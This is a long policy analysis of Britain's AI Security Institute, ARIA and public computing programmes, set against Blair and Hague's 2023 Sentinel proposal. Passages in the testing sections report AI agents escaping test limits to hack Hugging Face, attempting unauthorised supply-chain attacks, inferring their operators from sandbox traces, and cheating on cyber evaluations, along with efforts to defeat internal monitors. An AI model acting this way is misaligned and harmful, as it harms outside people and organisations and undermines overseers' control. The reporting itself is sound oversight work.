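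The AI Safety Institute has examined most of the important American models of the past two years, and the companies take its results seriously enough to keep supplying models. This record suggests that Blair and Hague were wrong about testing when they warned that an underfunded laboratory would be worse than none.

### Access by consent

The AI Safety Institute tests companies' models by voluntary agreement. The companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access, but in November 2023 ministers said only that they would "seek" the same for the institute. At Bletchley Park, 11 countries and several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety evaluations, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*.

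These promises have led to a good deal of testing. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. A year later it examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the people in charge of it.

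The institute's access has also deepened. Its researchers have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems. An ordinary customer could not have done that through an API. Blair and Hague wanted companies to open their models to Sentinel for "interrogation and analysis", and some of this work is close to that.

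It is harder to say how often companies have refused, because a company that turns down a request breaks no law and need not tell anyone. Outsiders know that the institute has tested more than 30 systems, but not how many others it asked for. They also cannot easily tell how long it had with each model. Legislation could have helped by requiring companies to disclose refusals, even without forcing them to hand over models.

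Voluntary agreements also do little about companies that have not signed them. Several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the AI Security Institute can download and test them without anyone's consent, but by then everybody else can download them too. In July 2026 the institute found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had similar hacking abilities to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

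That gap is roughly how long a government has to act on one of the institute's warnings. If testers find that a closed model can do something dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or restrict who uses it. Some months later, people may be able to download a model with the same ability and remove any safeguards. A rule that made Sentinel's evaluations compulsory for companies selling to participating governments would not have changed this.

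Some accidents also happen before an outside evaluator can find the problem. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, what companies had to report after such an incident, and whether their testing before release was good enough.

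Compulsory evaluation before release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. The government would have needed rules on how companies run dangerous experiments, or at least a requirement that they report accidents. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to begin by "ensuring best practice in the top AI labs", which might have covered this, but they wrote much more about access to models than about the safety of the laboratories.

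Narayan nearly conceded that the institute needed legal support. In his speech on 12 October he recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has more than a hundred experts but no AI law to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". That afternoon, the institute published its views on the technical practices that AI companies most urgently needed.

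### An escape during testing

The institute had its own accident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation went beyond their instructions and took sustained action against real people and organisations. In October the AI Security Institute published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it.

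A milder warning had come in April, when the institute's engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to reveal nothing about its surroundings. The agent still worked out which organisation it was in, inferred who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment was deliberate and harmed nobody, but it showed how much a capable agent could learn from small traces in its environment.

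Containment was one of Blair and Hague's red lines for Sentinel. The institute had a containment failure and continued to operate. It disclosed the incident, changed its security, and admitted on 1 October that there was more to do. It also ran simulations to test whether other models behaved the same way, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models did.

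The institute deserves credit for disclosing the incident, and the follow-up research may help companies that run similar tests. But the incident weakens the case for giving the institute more dangerous material, such as the code of leading models, until its security improves. It also confirms a worry that was fairly abstract in June 2023, when Blair and Hague wrote about containing "potentially dangerous systems" inside the laboratory and most AI models could do little except answer questions.

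### The cyber tests of 2026

The institute's most detailed public results concern hacking. Its researchers build simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and test how far a model can break in without human help. They also estimate the longest task a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 they estimated 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In a year, the tasks would become nearly three times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend.

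These models were also becoming too capable for the existing tests, so the institute built a harder one called Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a series of weaknesses that the designers had planted for the model to find. In Zero Energy, security specialists reviewed the design of a company network and nobody deliberately left a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model would have to find a route that the designers did not know about.

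The institute published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, but an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

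The test was easier for the models than real life would be. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. The results therefore show what GPT-6.2 Astra might do for someone who got round its safeguards, or what a future open-weight model might do for anyone, but not that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a well-defended company.

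In 2023, Blair and Hague thought the state lacked this kind of warning. Three years later, a government laboratory had the evidence to tell ministers and the public, within weeks of a model's release, that the model had crossed an important threshold.

The institute has been open about the weaknesses of its methods. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations, which makes a high score harder to interpret. It also found that models did better, and that the frontier seemed to advance at a different speed, when evaluators allowed them more computing time. A limit on computing time, set to save money, can therefore make a model look safer than it is. These findings support Blair and Hague's slogan that "regulation is research", since any law that relied on a fixed test score would have needed rewriting several times.

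The directors' letter to Burnham at the end of November went beyond the results of any single test. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Blair and Hague had imagined Sentinel advising governments on when superintelligent AI might arrive and helping to coordinate a slowdown. The institute now does something close to that advisory work, but coordinating a slowdown depends on Burnham's diplomacy, as it would have with Sentinel.

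### Partners instead of members

Blair and Hague wanted other countries to join Sentinel, much as they join a European research programme, but those countries set up their own institutes instead. When Sunak launched the British institute, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States and Singapore among the countries that had agreed to work with it. Britain and the United States made an agreement in April 2024 that covered joint testing, staff exchanges, and shared research and model access. Britain has since made arrangements with Canada, France, Germany and Australia, among others.

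The institutes also meet as a group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods and try to agree on what makes a good evaluation, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. In 2025 several of them jointly tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity problems and leaks of sensitive information. Testing the same system in several countries helps because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language.

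The network cannot inspect a company or order it to do anything, and it does not license models. Its members answer to their own governments. If the British institute decided that an American model was too dangerous to release, it could share its results with the American one, but only the American government could readily stop the company. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to have started forming an international regulatory function by 2028. The network is useful for preparing common standards, but it would need a treaty, or similar laws in many countries, before it could act as a regulator.

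Separate institutes have some advantages over a single British laboratory. A government is more likely to trust bad news about its own companies when its own staff have confirmed it. The institutes can also check one another's work, which matters in a field with so few settled methods. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it was behind the leading closed American models at hacking. A British laboratory working alone could have reached the same conclusion, but the American government would have had less reason to rely on it. However, separate institutes require every country to find its own scarce experts, whereas Blair and Hague's plan would have pooled them.

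Britain has kept a central role in the international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, because the AI Safety Institute provides its secretariat. The report summarises existing research and does not recommend policies. Leaving out recommendations made it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to take part, including China, which signed the Bletchley declaration but would have been unlikely to join a British-led laboratory.

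### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI.

The change removed biased outputs and "systemic discrimination", which ministers had listed among the evaluation priorities in 2023. People harmed by a discriminatory system, such as those who lose a job or a benefit, now have to look to other regulators for protection. The institute kept some of its work on society, and has since studied how AI persuades people, what information chatbots give voters, why models produce flattering answers, and how much AI speeds up ordinary office tasks.

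The timing of the new name suggests that diplomacy played a part. Days before the change, at the AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised excessive concern about safety, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name later that year. British ministers may also have thought that "security" would sound more serious to voters. The new name was slightly odd, because the institute's founding document had defined AI security narrowly, as the protection of AI systems from attack. Most of the institute's work on weapons and loss of control fell under the document's definition of safety.

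The renaming in February 2025 brought the institute closer to Sentinel. Blair and Hague had listed bias among the risks of AI, but they designed Sentinel to understand and control very powerful systems. The renamed institute concentrated on much the same problem.

In July 2026, the UK government moved responsibility for the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Its directors are now closer to the prime minister, the one person who can make every department respond to a warning. Their November letter led to a prime ministerial statement within a day, which would have been less likely if the letter had gone through a junior minister's office.

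The move also put the institute alongside the AI Taskforce, whose job is to spread AI through public services and increase growth. Narayan has responsibilities for both. Ministers who have promised voters an AI boom may not want to hear that the latest models are unsafe, and no statute protects the institute if they decide to cut its budget or narrow its remit again. So far Burnham has welcomed its warnings and asked it to publish them, but a later prime minister could do otherwise without asking Parliament.

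### The search for other kinds of AI

Sentinel's third objective was to fund approaches that companies were neglecting, especially algorithms that researchers could understand and control. In 2023 ministers gave the institute a modest version of this task, which was to support promising safety research that others had left "underexplored". The institute does this mainly through grants. Its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under human control, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. By then the fund had reached £27 million, including contributions from partners.

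In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to find out whether mathematical proofs could guarantee that an AI system would behave safely. For example, an AI system might propose how to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must not happen, such as a line overloading. The AI system would then have to prove that its plan will keep within those limits, or that the chance of exceeding them is below a set figure. A simpler program would check the proof and block the plan if the proof fails.

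This differs from what Blair and Hague had in mind, since nobody needs to understand how the AI system produced its plan. That may make it more practical, because a checker can work with whatever system is best at the time.

The proof covers only the engineers' model, though, so it guarantees little if the real grid behaves differently. The method also needs a precise definition of harm. Engineers can write one for an overloaded power line, but this is much harder for an assistant that talks to millions of people about their health, politics or relationships. Safeguarded AI might therefore make AI safer in factories and power stations without doing the same for the general-purpose models that worried Blair and Hague most.

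In June 2023 Blair and Hague asked for ARIA to receive at least £2 billion a year. They did not want the government to reserve any of this for AI, because ARIA was supposed to choose its own subjects, but they expected its leaders to choose AI anyway. ARIA's leaders did choose AI, but the government had given them far less money, £800 million to cover the agency's first few years.

ARIA's independence has since raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Its chair is Matt Clifford, the investor who advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain at ARIA, which she called "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two. Blair and Hague's plan for Sentinel also lacked safeguards against conflicts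 of interest among its leaders.

The newest attempt at the third objective came from UKRI. On 4 March 2026, in *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, ministers offered up to £40 million over six years for a laboratory that would rethink how AI works. They hoped it would fix some basic faults in existing models, such as invented facts, poor memory and unpredictable reasoning, and make future systems more transparent. The scheme was meant to reduce British dependence on large companies, but Raia Hadsell, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, chaired the panel that judged the applications.

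The panel's competition produced two winners. On 23 June, the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* raised the maximum to £60 million, in addition to the computing time worth tens of millions that ministers had offered from the start.

University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, or SOFAIR, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Its head, David Barber, wants to use ideas from mathematics, statistics and neuroscience to design open-source models that run on widely available hardware, perhaps including home computers.

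Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, or BOLD, with University College London and Imperial College London. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, one of the lab's aims is to replace backpropagation, the calculation that almost every AI company uses during training to work out how much each number in a network contributed to an error. Alternatives might need less memory and energy. BOLD's researchers will also train AI to collaborate with scientists, and train robots to learn from limited data. The lab plans to start by hiring 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students.

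Both laboratories meet one of Blair and Hague's aims by funding ideas that large companies have little reason to pursue. BOLD's leader, Jakob Foerster, says Britain cannot win by outspending those companies. But the two laboratories share £60 million over six years, or £10 million a year, which is 1 per cent of the yardstick for Sentinel. Adding all the funding for Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project brings the total to about £146 million over several years, which is less than DeepMind spent, on average, every two months in 2023.

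The purpose has also changed. Sentinel was meant to seek AI that was safer because people could understand it. Ministers mentioned transparency in March, but by June they were mostly promising AI that would be cheaper and easier for businesses to adopt. BOLD does aim for systems that operate safely, and more dependable models are often safer, but controlling very powerful AI is neither laboratory's main task.

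Success could even make that control harder. BOLD intends to publish its models' weights and training software, and both laboratories want capable AI that does not need huge data centres. Governments can now watch the most advanced developers partly because those developers need so many chips in one place. A small group that could train a comparable model on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Blair and Hague wanted strong information security for Sentinel partly to stop dangerous discoveries from spreading, whereas these laboratories have openness as a founding principle. Openness is reasonable while their models are small, but they will need a plan for deciding what to withhold if one of their ideas works very well.

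UKRI gave each laboratory about £8 million to start with and made the remaining £44 million or so depend on an assessment in autumn 2026, when it would look for early progress and solid plans. A funder has good reason to be careful with two new organisations spread across several universities, but an assessment within about five months of the announcement can test little more than recruitment and paperwork. Researchers who know it is coming may also choose safer projects than the ones they were hired to attempt.

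## Ten times more public computing power

The AI Security Institute has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a pool of public chips that it shares with universities and start-ups. When Blair and Hague published their report in June 2023, the government had promised the pool in the Budget but had not yet built it. They asked ministers to buy ten times as many chips as planned and to reach exascale about two years early.

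### The review and the counter-proposal

The institute wanted to enlarge a plan from Zoubin Ghahramani's panel, which wrote the UK government's compute review. The panel found that British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100s, then the usual chip for training large models. Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, had 14,000 and Perlmutter, in the United States, had 6,000, though both served other sciences as well as AI.

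The panel asked for at least 3,000 new top-grade accelerators for academic projects, and wanted the pool to open in the summer of 2023. The French-led team behind Bloom had used 384 A100s for four months, and a Chinese team had trained GLM-130B on 768 for a little over two months. Each project used about 46,000 chip-days, which 3,000 chips could have supplied in about 15 days. The panel also described a British project by researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind, who were using neural networks to predict how molecules behave. They needed 850,000 chip-hours and got them on a German supercomputer because no public machine in Britain was big enough. The work would have taken 12 days on 3,000 chips.

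The panel proposed reaching exascale in two steps. The government would first install a machine of at least 250 petaflops, a quarter of an exaflop and about 12 times the power of ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. It would then expand the machine to a full exaflop by 2026. The delay was meant to give scientists time to rewrite much of their software to run on accelerators.

Blair and Hague objected that 3,000 accelerators were "a mere ten per cent" of what OpenAI had used to train one model. They also complained that an exascale machine in 2026 would let the whole British state train about one model of GPT-4's size, four years after OpenAI had done it. They recommended 30,000 accelerators and wanted the AI taskforce to decide when to review that number. They also recommended reaching exascale within a year, "renting compute time if necessary". Researchers who wanted the most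 computing power would have to accept extra scrutiny.

The proposals included no cost estimate for any of this. Their comparison with the HS2 railway applied to science and technology infrastructure in general, and 30,000 chips would have cost far less than a railway. Isambard-AI, the largest machine the government later bought, has 5,448 chips and cost about £225 million, so the whole price works out at about £41,000 a chip. At that rate, 30,000 chips would have cost about £1.2 billion.

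### Checking the arithmetic

Blair and Hague's case for hurrying rested on their estimate that the compute behind leading models doubled every six months, which means 20 doublings, or roughly million-fold growth, in a decade. But they also wrote that GPT-4 had used about 200 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and a 200-fold increase over those six years means one doubling about every nine months. Doubling every six months would have multiplied compute by 4,096. At the slower rate, compute would grow about 10,000-fold in a decade. The comparison does not refute the six-month estimate, because AlphaGo may have used an unusually large amount of compute for its time.

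The number of chips is easier to test, because the time a training run takes follows from four quantities:

training days = total operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

The last figure is the number of seconds in a day. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, which is lower than 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

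Training a model like GPT-4 takes about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. OpenAI has not published the figure, but this outside estimate is in line with that of Epoch AI, the research group that Blair and Hague's footnotes cite on AI computing trends. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second. The 35 per cent utilisation is an assumption, though a reasonable one for large training runs of the time.

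One A100 then does about 9.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations a day. The review's 3,000 chips would have needed about 707 days to train such a model, and Blair and Hague's 30,000 about 71 days. At 50 per cent utilisation, they would have needed 495 and 49 days.

The smaller pool therefore could not realistically have produced a model like GPT-4. Two years is too long to tie up every chip in a national resource, and the model would have been out of date before it was finished. The larger pool could have trained it in a little over two months. Blair and Hague's arithmetic is correct here, and their target of 30,000 chips came from their estimate of how many one company had already used.

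That makes it an odd target for a report that had dropped the idea of a state-built ChatGPT. Sentinel would have needed many chips to look for new kinds of AI, but far fewer for testing. Academic researchers would have shared the rest, and Blair and Hague did not estimate how many chips those researchers could use. The review had a better argument for a large pool. It reported Anthropic's suggestion that the American public sector would need around 100,000 top-grade chips to compete with private laboratories. By that standard, neither number of chips would have been enough for Britain to keep up.

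### Two kinds of exaflop

The speeds of an exascale supercomputer and an AI supercomputer can both be given in exaflops, but the two figures measure different things. Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. A 64-bit number can have about 16 significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number has two or three, and an eight-bit number has fewer.

Scientists who simulate the climate or a jet engine usually want 64-bit numbers, because their programs repeat calculations so many times that small rounding errors can build up. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers, because each step changes the network only slightly and later steps can correct earlier errors. The circuits for shorter numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations.

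Exascale refers to speed in 64-bit arithmetic. In *The UK Exascale Project Summary* (2023), project director Mark Parsons set the British target at one exaflop on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves an enormous set of equations. AI ratings normally use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and give the manufacturer's theoretical maximum instead of a measured speed. Manufacturers also base some ratings on the assumption that the chip can skip half of its multiplications because they involve zeros.

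The two measures differ greatly. The review listed Leonardo at ten exaflops of "AI performance", while Parsons listed it at 249 petaflops on Linpack, a fortieth as much. Isambard-AI is rated at about 21 exaflops for AI but about 217 petaflops on Linpack, roughly a fifth of what an exascale computer needs.

Blair and Hague complained that an exascale machine could train only about one model like GPT-4. That might well seem right if one uses the machine's 64-bit speed, since 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 10<sup>18</sup> a second would take 231 days, before allowing for other users. But the training is 16-bit work, which the machine can do faster. Parsons expected the British machine to have about 24,000 graphics processors. Even if each had been no faster than an A100, they could have trained the model in 88 days, or in about a month with chips three times as fast. Over a five-year life,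 the machine could have trained at least 20 such models if it had done nothing else.

The machine would have done much besides AI, as Blair and Hague pointed out. The government also wanted it for simulation, and had reserved 20 per cent of it for industry. Blair and Hague were right about the competing uses, but they understated what the machine could do for AI.

### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The government built the AI part of the plan first. In September 2023 it chose the University of Bristol to host the Isambard-AI supercomputer. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, it raised the AI Research Resource's budget from £100 million to £300 million and confirmed a second machine, Dawn, at Cambridge. Three weeks later the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised another £500 million for AI computing in his Autumn Statement.

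| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Budget promises an exascale computer and the AI Research Resource | About £900 million |
| November 2023 | Sunak's government enlarges the AI Research Resource | £300 million, up from £100 million |
| November 2023 | Autumn Statement promises more AI computing | £500 million |
| August 2024 | Labour shelves the exascale computer and the Autumn Statement money | £1.3 billion withdrawn |
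| June 2025 | Labour revives the Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million |
| July 2025 | Roadmap expands the AI Research Resource to 2030 | Over £1 billion |
| January 2026 | Upgrade to Dawn | £36 million |
| June 2026 | National AI supercomputer | £750 million |

Of the decisions on computing, the autumn increases are the most likely to reflect Blair and Hague's influence. They had asked for a much bigger pool in June, and by November Isambard-AI alone was going to have more than 5,000 chips instead of the 3,000 in the review. But Sunak was also hosting a summit and wanted something to announce, and his taskforce needed computing power for its own research. Blair and Hague may have strengthened the case for spending more, but ministers did not adopt their figure of 30,000 or their one-year deadline for exascale.

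Dawn was ready first, and a small section of Isambard-AI followed in the spring of 2024. In June 2024, a year after Blair and Hague's report, the two together had about 1,200 accelerators. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025, less than two years after the government chose Bristol.

Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reported on the first official evaluation, which the consultancy London Economics carried out for the government. The consultants called the building speed "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure. They counted 414 projects from 43 universities, and about two-fifths of users told them that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users had received free computing time, which gave them a reason to report good results. The building speed is a firmer finding, and it partly vindicates Blair and Hague, who had insisted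 that the state could move faster than usual.

### The Edinburgh machine

The exascale project went much worse. In October 2023 the government chose Edinburgh, where ARCHER2 already was, as the site. In August 2024, a month after winning the general election, Labour shelved the project, on which Sunak's government had planned to spend £800 million. It also dropped the £500 million announced in the Autumn Statement. Ministers said the Conservatives had promised the money without setting it aside. The Conservatives disagreed, and Salmon says the argument went on for a long time.

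Some scientists had worried about this from the start. In *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, Coveney and Highfield (2023) welcomed the Budget promise four days after Hunt made it but pointed out that it was still subject to a business case. In 2010 the research council responsible for supercomputing had announced that Britain would have no national supercomputer after 2012. Peter Coveney, who runs a computational science centre at University College London, led a campaign against the decision, and the science minister, David Willetts, found about £600 million. Momentum faded when Willetts left, and Edinburgh got two successive machines that had no graphics processors.

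Coveney and Highfield also doubted that the funding was sufficient. They expected an exascale machine to cost at least £500 million, and software and skilled staff to cost the same again. The total of £1 billion exceeded the Budget's £900 million, which was also supposed to pay for the AI Research Resource. Coveney had an interest in the matter because his research depends on supercomputers, but his estimate was in line with the cost of the American machine Frontier, about $600 million. He and Highfield also thought, correctly, that 2026 would be hard to achieve.

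Labour changed its mind in June 2025 and promised up to £750 million for the supercomputer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published the following month, gave early 2027 as the expected opening date. The department said the computer would rank among the top five of the day, but did not call it exascale. In mid-2025 the fifth-ranked machine ran at a little over half an exaflop, so Britain may get its supercomputer without reaching the threshold that the review, the Budget, and Blair and Hague had all set.

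Even the new date looks difficult to meet. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, signed a steel beam at the site. The beam completed the building's frame, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. EPCC's staff still have to fit out the building and install and test the computer. If they finish in 2027, they will be about three years later than Blair and Hague wanted.

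The ten-month pause mattered more than its length suggests because the existing machines kept ageing. In 2023, ARCHER2's managers expected to retire it in 2025. By July 2025, according to the roadmap, most of Britain's public research computers were within 18 months of the end of their lives.

### The twentyfold target

In January 2025 Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended increasing the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, and Keir Starmer's government agreed. This increase is not directly comparable with the tenfold one Blair and Hague wanted, because theirs started from the review's 3,000 chips and Clifford's started from a pool that already included Isambard-AI.

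techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) complained that the plan left out exascale altogether and did not seem to rest on a proper study of what researchers needed. The trade body's members had seen the review's programme shelved after two years, and some were puzzled that officials needed another six months to write a new one. Many of those members sell computing services, but universities and companies planning their own purchases had the same reason to want a policy that lasted.

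The roadmap put numbers on the target, with the AI Research Resource growing from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 in 2030 for a little over £1 billion. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained the unit without specifying how precise the arithmetic had to be. Chipmakers now advertise speeds for 4-bit numbers, which are even higher than those for 8-bit numbers, so officials could reach 420 partly by changing the measure. A target in 16-bit operations, or in the time a machine takes to complete a standard training task, would be harder to manipulate.

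The funding will also be enough only if prices fall quickly. Isambard-AI cost more than £10 million per AI exaflop, while the roadmap allows about £2.5 million for each of the next 399. Chips have been improving quickly enough to make this possible, though the worldwide rush to buy them could raise prices.

Twentyfold growth in five years means doubling about every 14 months. The same roadmap forecast that demand for compute at the frontier of AI would grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If both forecasts are right, public researchers will have far more computing power in 2030 than in 2025 but will be about 500 times further behind the leading companies.

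In January 2026 the government promised the £36 million for Dawn. UKRI included it in its first AI strategy the next month, along with up to £250 million for rented cloud capacity, which ministers had announced earlier in the roadmap. The £750 million for a national AI supercomputer followed in June. The roadmap had already set aside about £750 million for later expansion of the AI Research Resource, so this may be the same money, now assigned to a specific machine. It is separate from the £750 million for Edinburgh. October's package for AI added chip-design facilities, also in Edinburgh.

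### How near Britain came to 30,000

Some chips are much faster than others, so counting them is misleading. Comparing each chip's 16-bit speed with that of an A100, using the manufacturers' figures, is fairer.

| Machine | Accelerators | Speed of each (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | A100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | 839 | About 2,750 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 989 | About 17,270 |
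| Total | 6,472 | | About 20,000 |

By July 2025 Britain therefore had about two-thirds of what Blair and Hague had asked for, if they meant chips like the A100. If they meant the best chip available at the time, it had 6,472 of the 30,000, or 22 per cent. They wrote only "accelerators", and Nvidia's H100, about three times as fast as the A100, was already on sale in June 2023. They more likely meant chips like the A100, because they took the number from OpenAI's training of GPT-4, which was too early to use the H100.

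On either reading, the government more than doubled the review's minimum, but did so two years after the date the review had set. Isambard-AI could train a model like GPT-4 in about 123 days if nobody else used it. Adding Dawn would not shorten this much, because the two machines are in different cities and use different makes of chip.

The owned machines reached 30,000 A100 equivalents in 2026 only if the Dawn upgrade was large enough. Cambridge would have had to grow from 2,750 to about 12,700, buying nearly 10,000 for £36 million, or £3,600 each. Isambard-AI's A100 equivalents cost about £13,000 each. The newest chips might have closed that gap, but only at a very good price.

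Rented capacity would make the target easier to reach. At an assumed £2 an hour for an H100, £250 million would buy 125 million hours. Spread over four years, that equals about 3,600 H100s, or 11,300 A100 equivalents, running continuously. With those included, Britain should pass 30,000 once the contracts are in full use, probably in 2026 or 2027. Meeting the 2030 target on the same measure as in 2025 would take the total to between 350,000 and 400,000.

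If the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months after 2022, a leading model in 2025 needed 64 times as much as GPT-4. Blair and Hague's pool of 30,000 A100s would have taken more than 12 years to train it.

### Cost and obsolescence

That last figure is also the best argument against buying so many chips at once. The panel estimated that a large computer lasts about five years before its owner has to replace it or upgrade it heavily. Even good machines fall quickly in the rankings. Isambard-AI went from the world's 11th most powerful supercomputer in November 2025 to 15th a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

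A buyer can therefore save money by waiting. Blair and Hague expected that, if computing power per pound doubled every two years, a given model would become 32 times cheaper to train over a decade. At that rate, waiting one year saves almost 30 per cent. Expecting faster progress in AI makes a single large order look worse, but the report used the speed of progress to argue for one.

But waiting has a drawback, because research groups without computers lose people to places that have them. One researcher told Ghahramani's panel that European machines had given them six times as many chip-hours as they could get in Britain. Older chips also remain useful, since a five-year-old A100 trains a small scientific model as well as it did when new. A government can spread the risk by buying some chips every year, as the roadmap proposes, so that part of the pool is always fairly new. The panel's two-step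 plan for exascale had the same advantage.

Electricity is a continuing cost. Frontier uses 22.7 megawatts for 37,888 graphics processors, or about 600 watts per processor including the rest of the machine. At that rate, 30,000 processors would need 18 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town. An existing site may not have that much power to spare. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that a lack of power could delay a much larger project into the next decade.

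Total spending has stayed well below the level Blair and Hague had in mind for science and technology. The roadmap commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. That is less than 1 per cent of what the biggest cloud companies committed to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone, which the department puts at more than $300 billion.

### Owning or renting

In 2020 OpenAI rented 10,000 graphics processors on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Meta also ran some of its training there. If the leading companies could train models on rented computers, a government could presumably do the same, and it would get chips sooner than by building a data centre. Suppliers had told the panel that an exascale machine would take about 18 months once the contract was signed, so Blair and Hague's one-year deadline could be met only by renting.

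Governments often sign long contracts or buy equipment outright to save money. Blair and Hague called these savings "inflexibility discounts" and thought they were often a bad bargain in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Coveney and Highfield took the opposite view. They argued that a supercomputer, a single machine whose thousands of processors exchange results over very fast connections, would always beat the cloud for large simulations. The Imperial and DeepMind chemists had also found that commercial cloud services were too expensive and lacked fast enough links between accelerators. Cloud companies have since built much better connections for AI customers, so this objection has weakened for training models, but it remains stronger for the simulations that scientists want to run in Edinburgh.

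Whether buying is cheaper than renting depends mostly on how busy the machine is. Over five years, Isambard-AI's chips could run for a total of about 239 million hours. If researchers use 80 per cent of those hours, the £225 million purchase costs £1.18 per hour used, before electricity and staff. If they use 20 per cent, it costs £4.72. Renting at £2 an hour would be a worse deal than buying at 80 per cent use, but a better one at 20 per cent. Public machines in Britain are usually very busy. ARCHER2 averaged 88 per cent use in its first two years, and managers regard anything above 80 per cent as nearly full.

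This supports owning enough computers to meet steady demand and renting more for the peaks. The government has chosen roughly this approach. Its roadmap keeps publicly controlled supercomputers at the centre, uses the cloud for sudden needs and lighter work, and invites private companies to help build and perhaps run new machines. techUK also suggested giving researchers credits to spend with cloud companies, an idea Blair and Hague had included in 2023. Credits are quick to issue, but once spent they leave neither the researcher nor the state with a computer.

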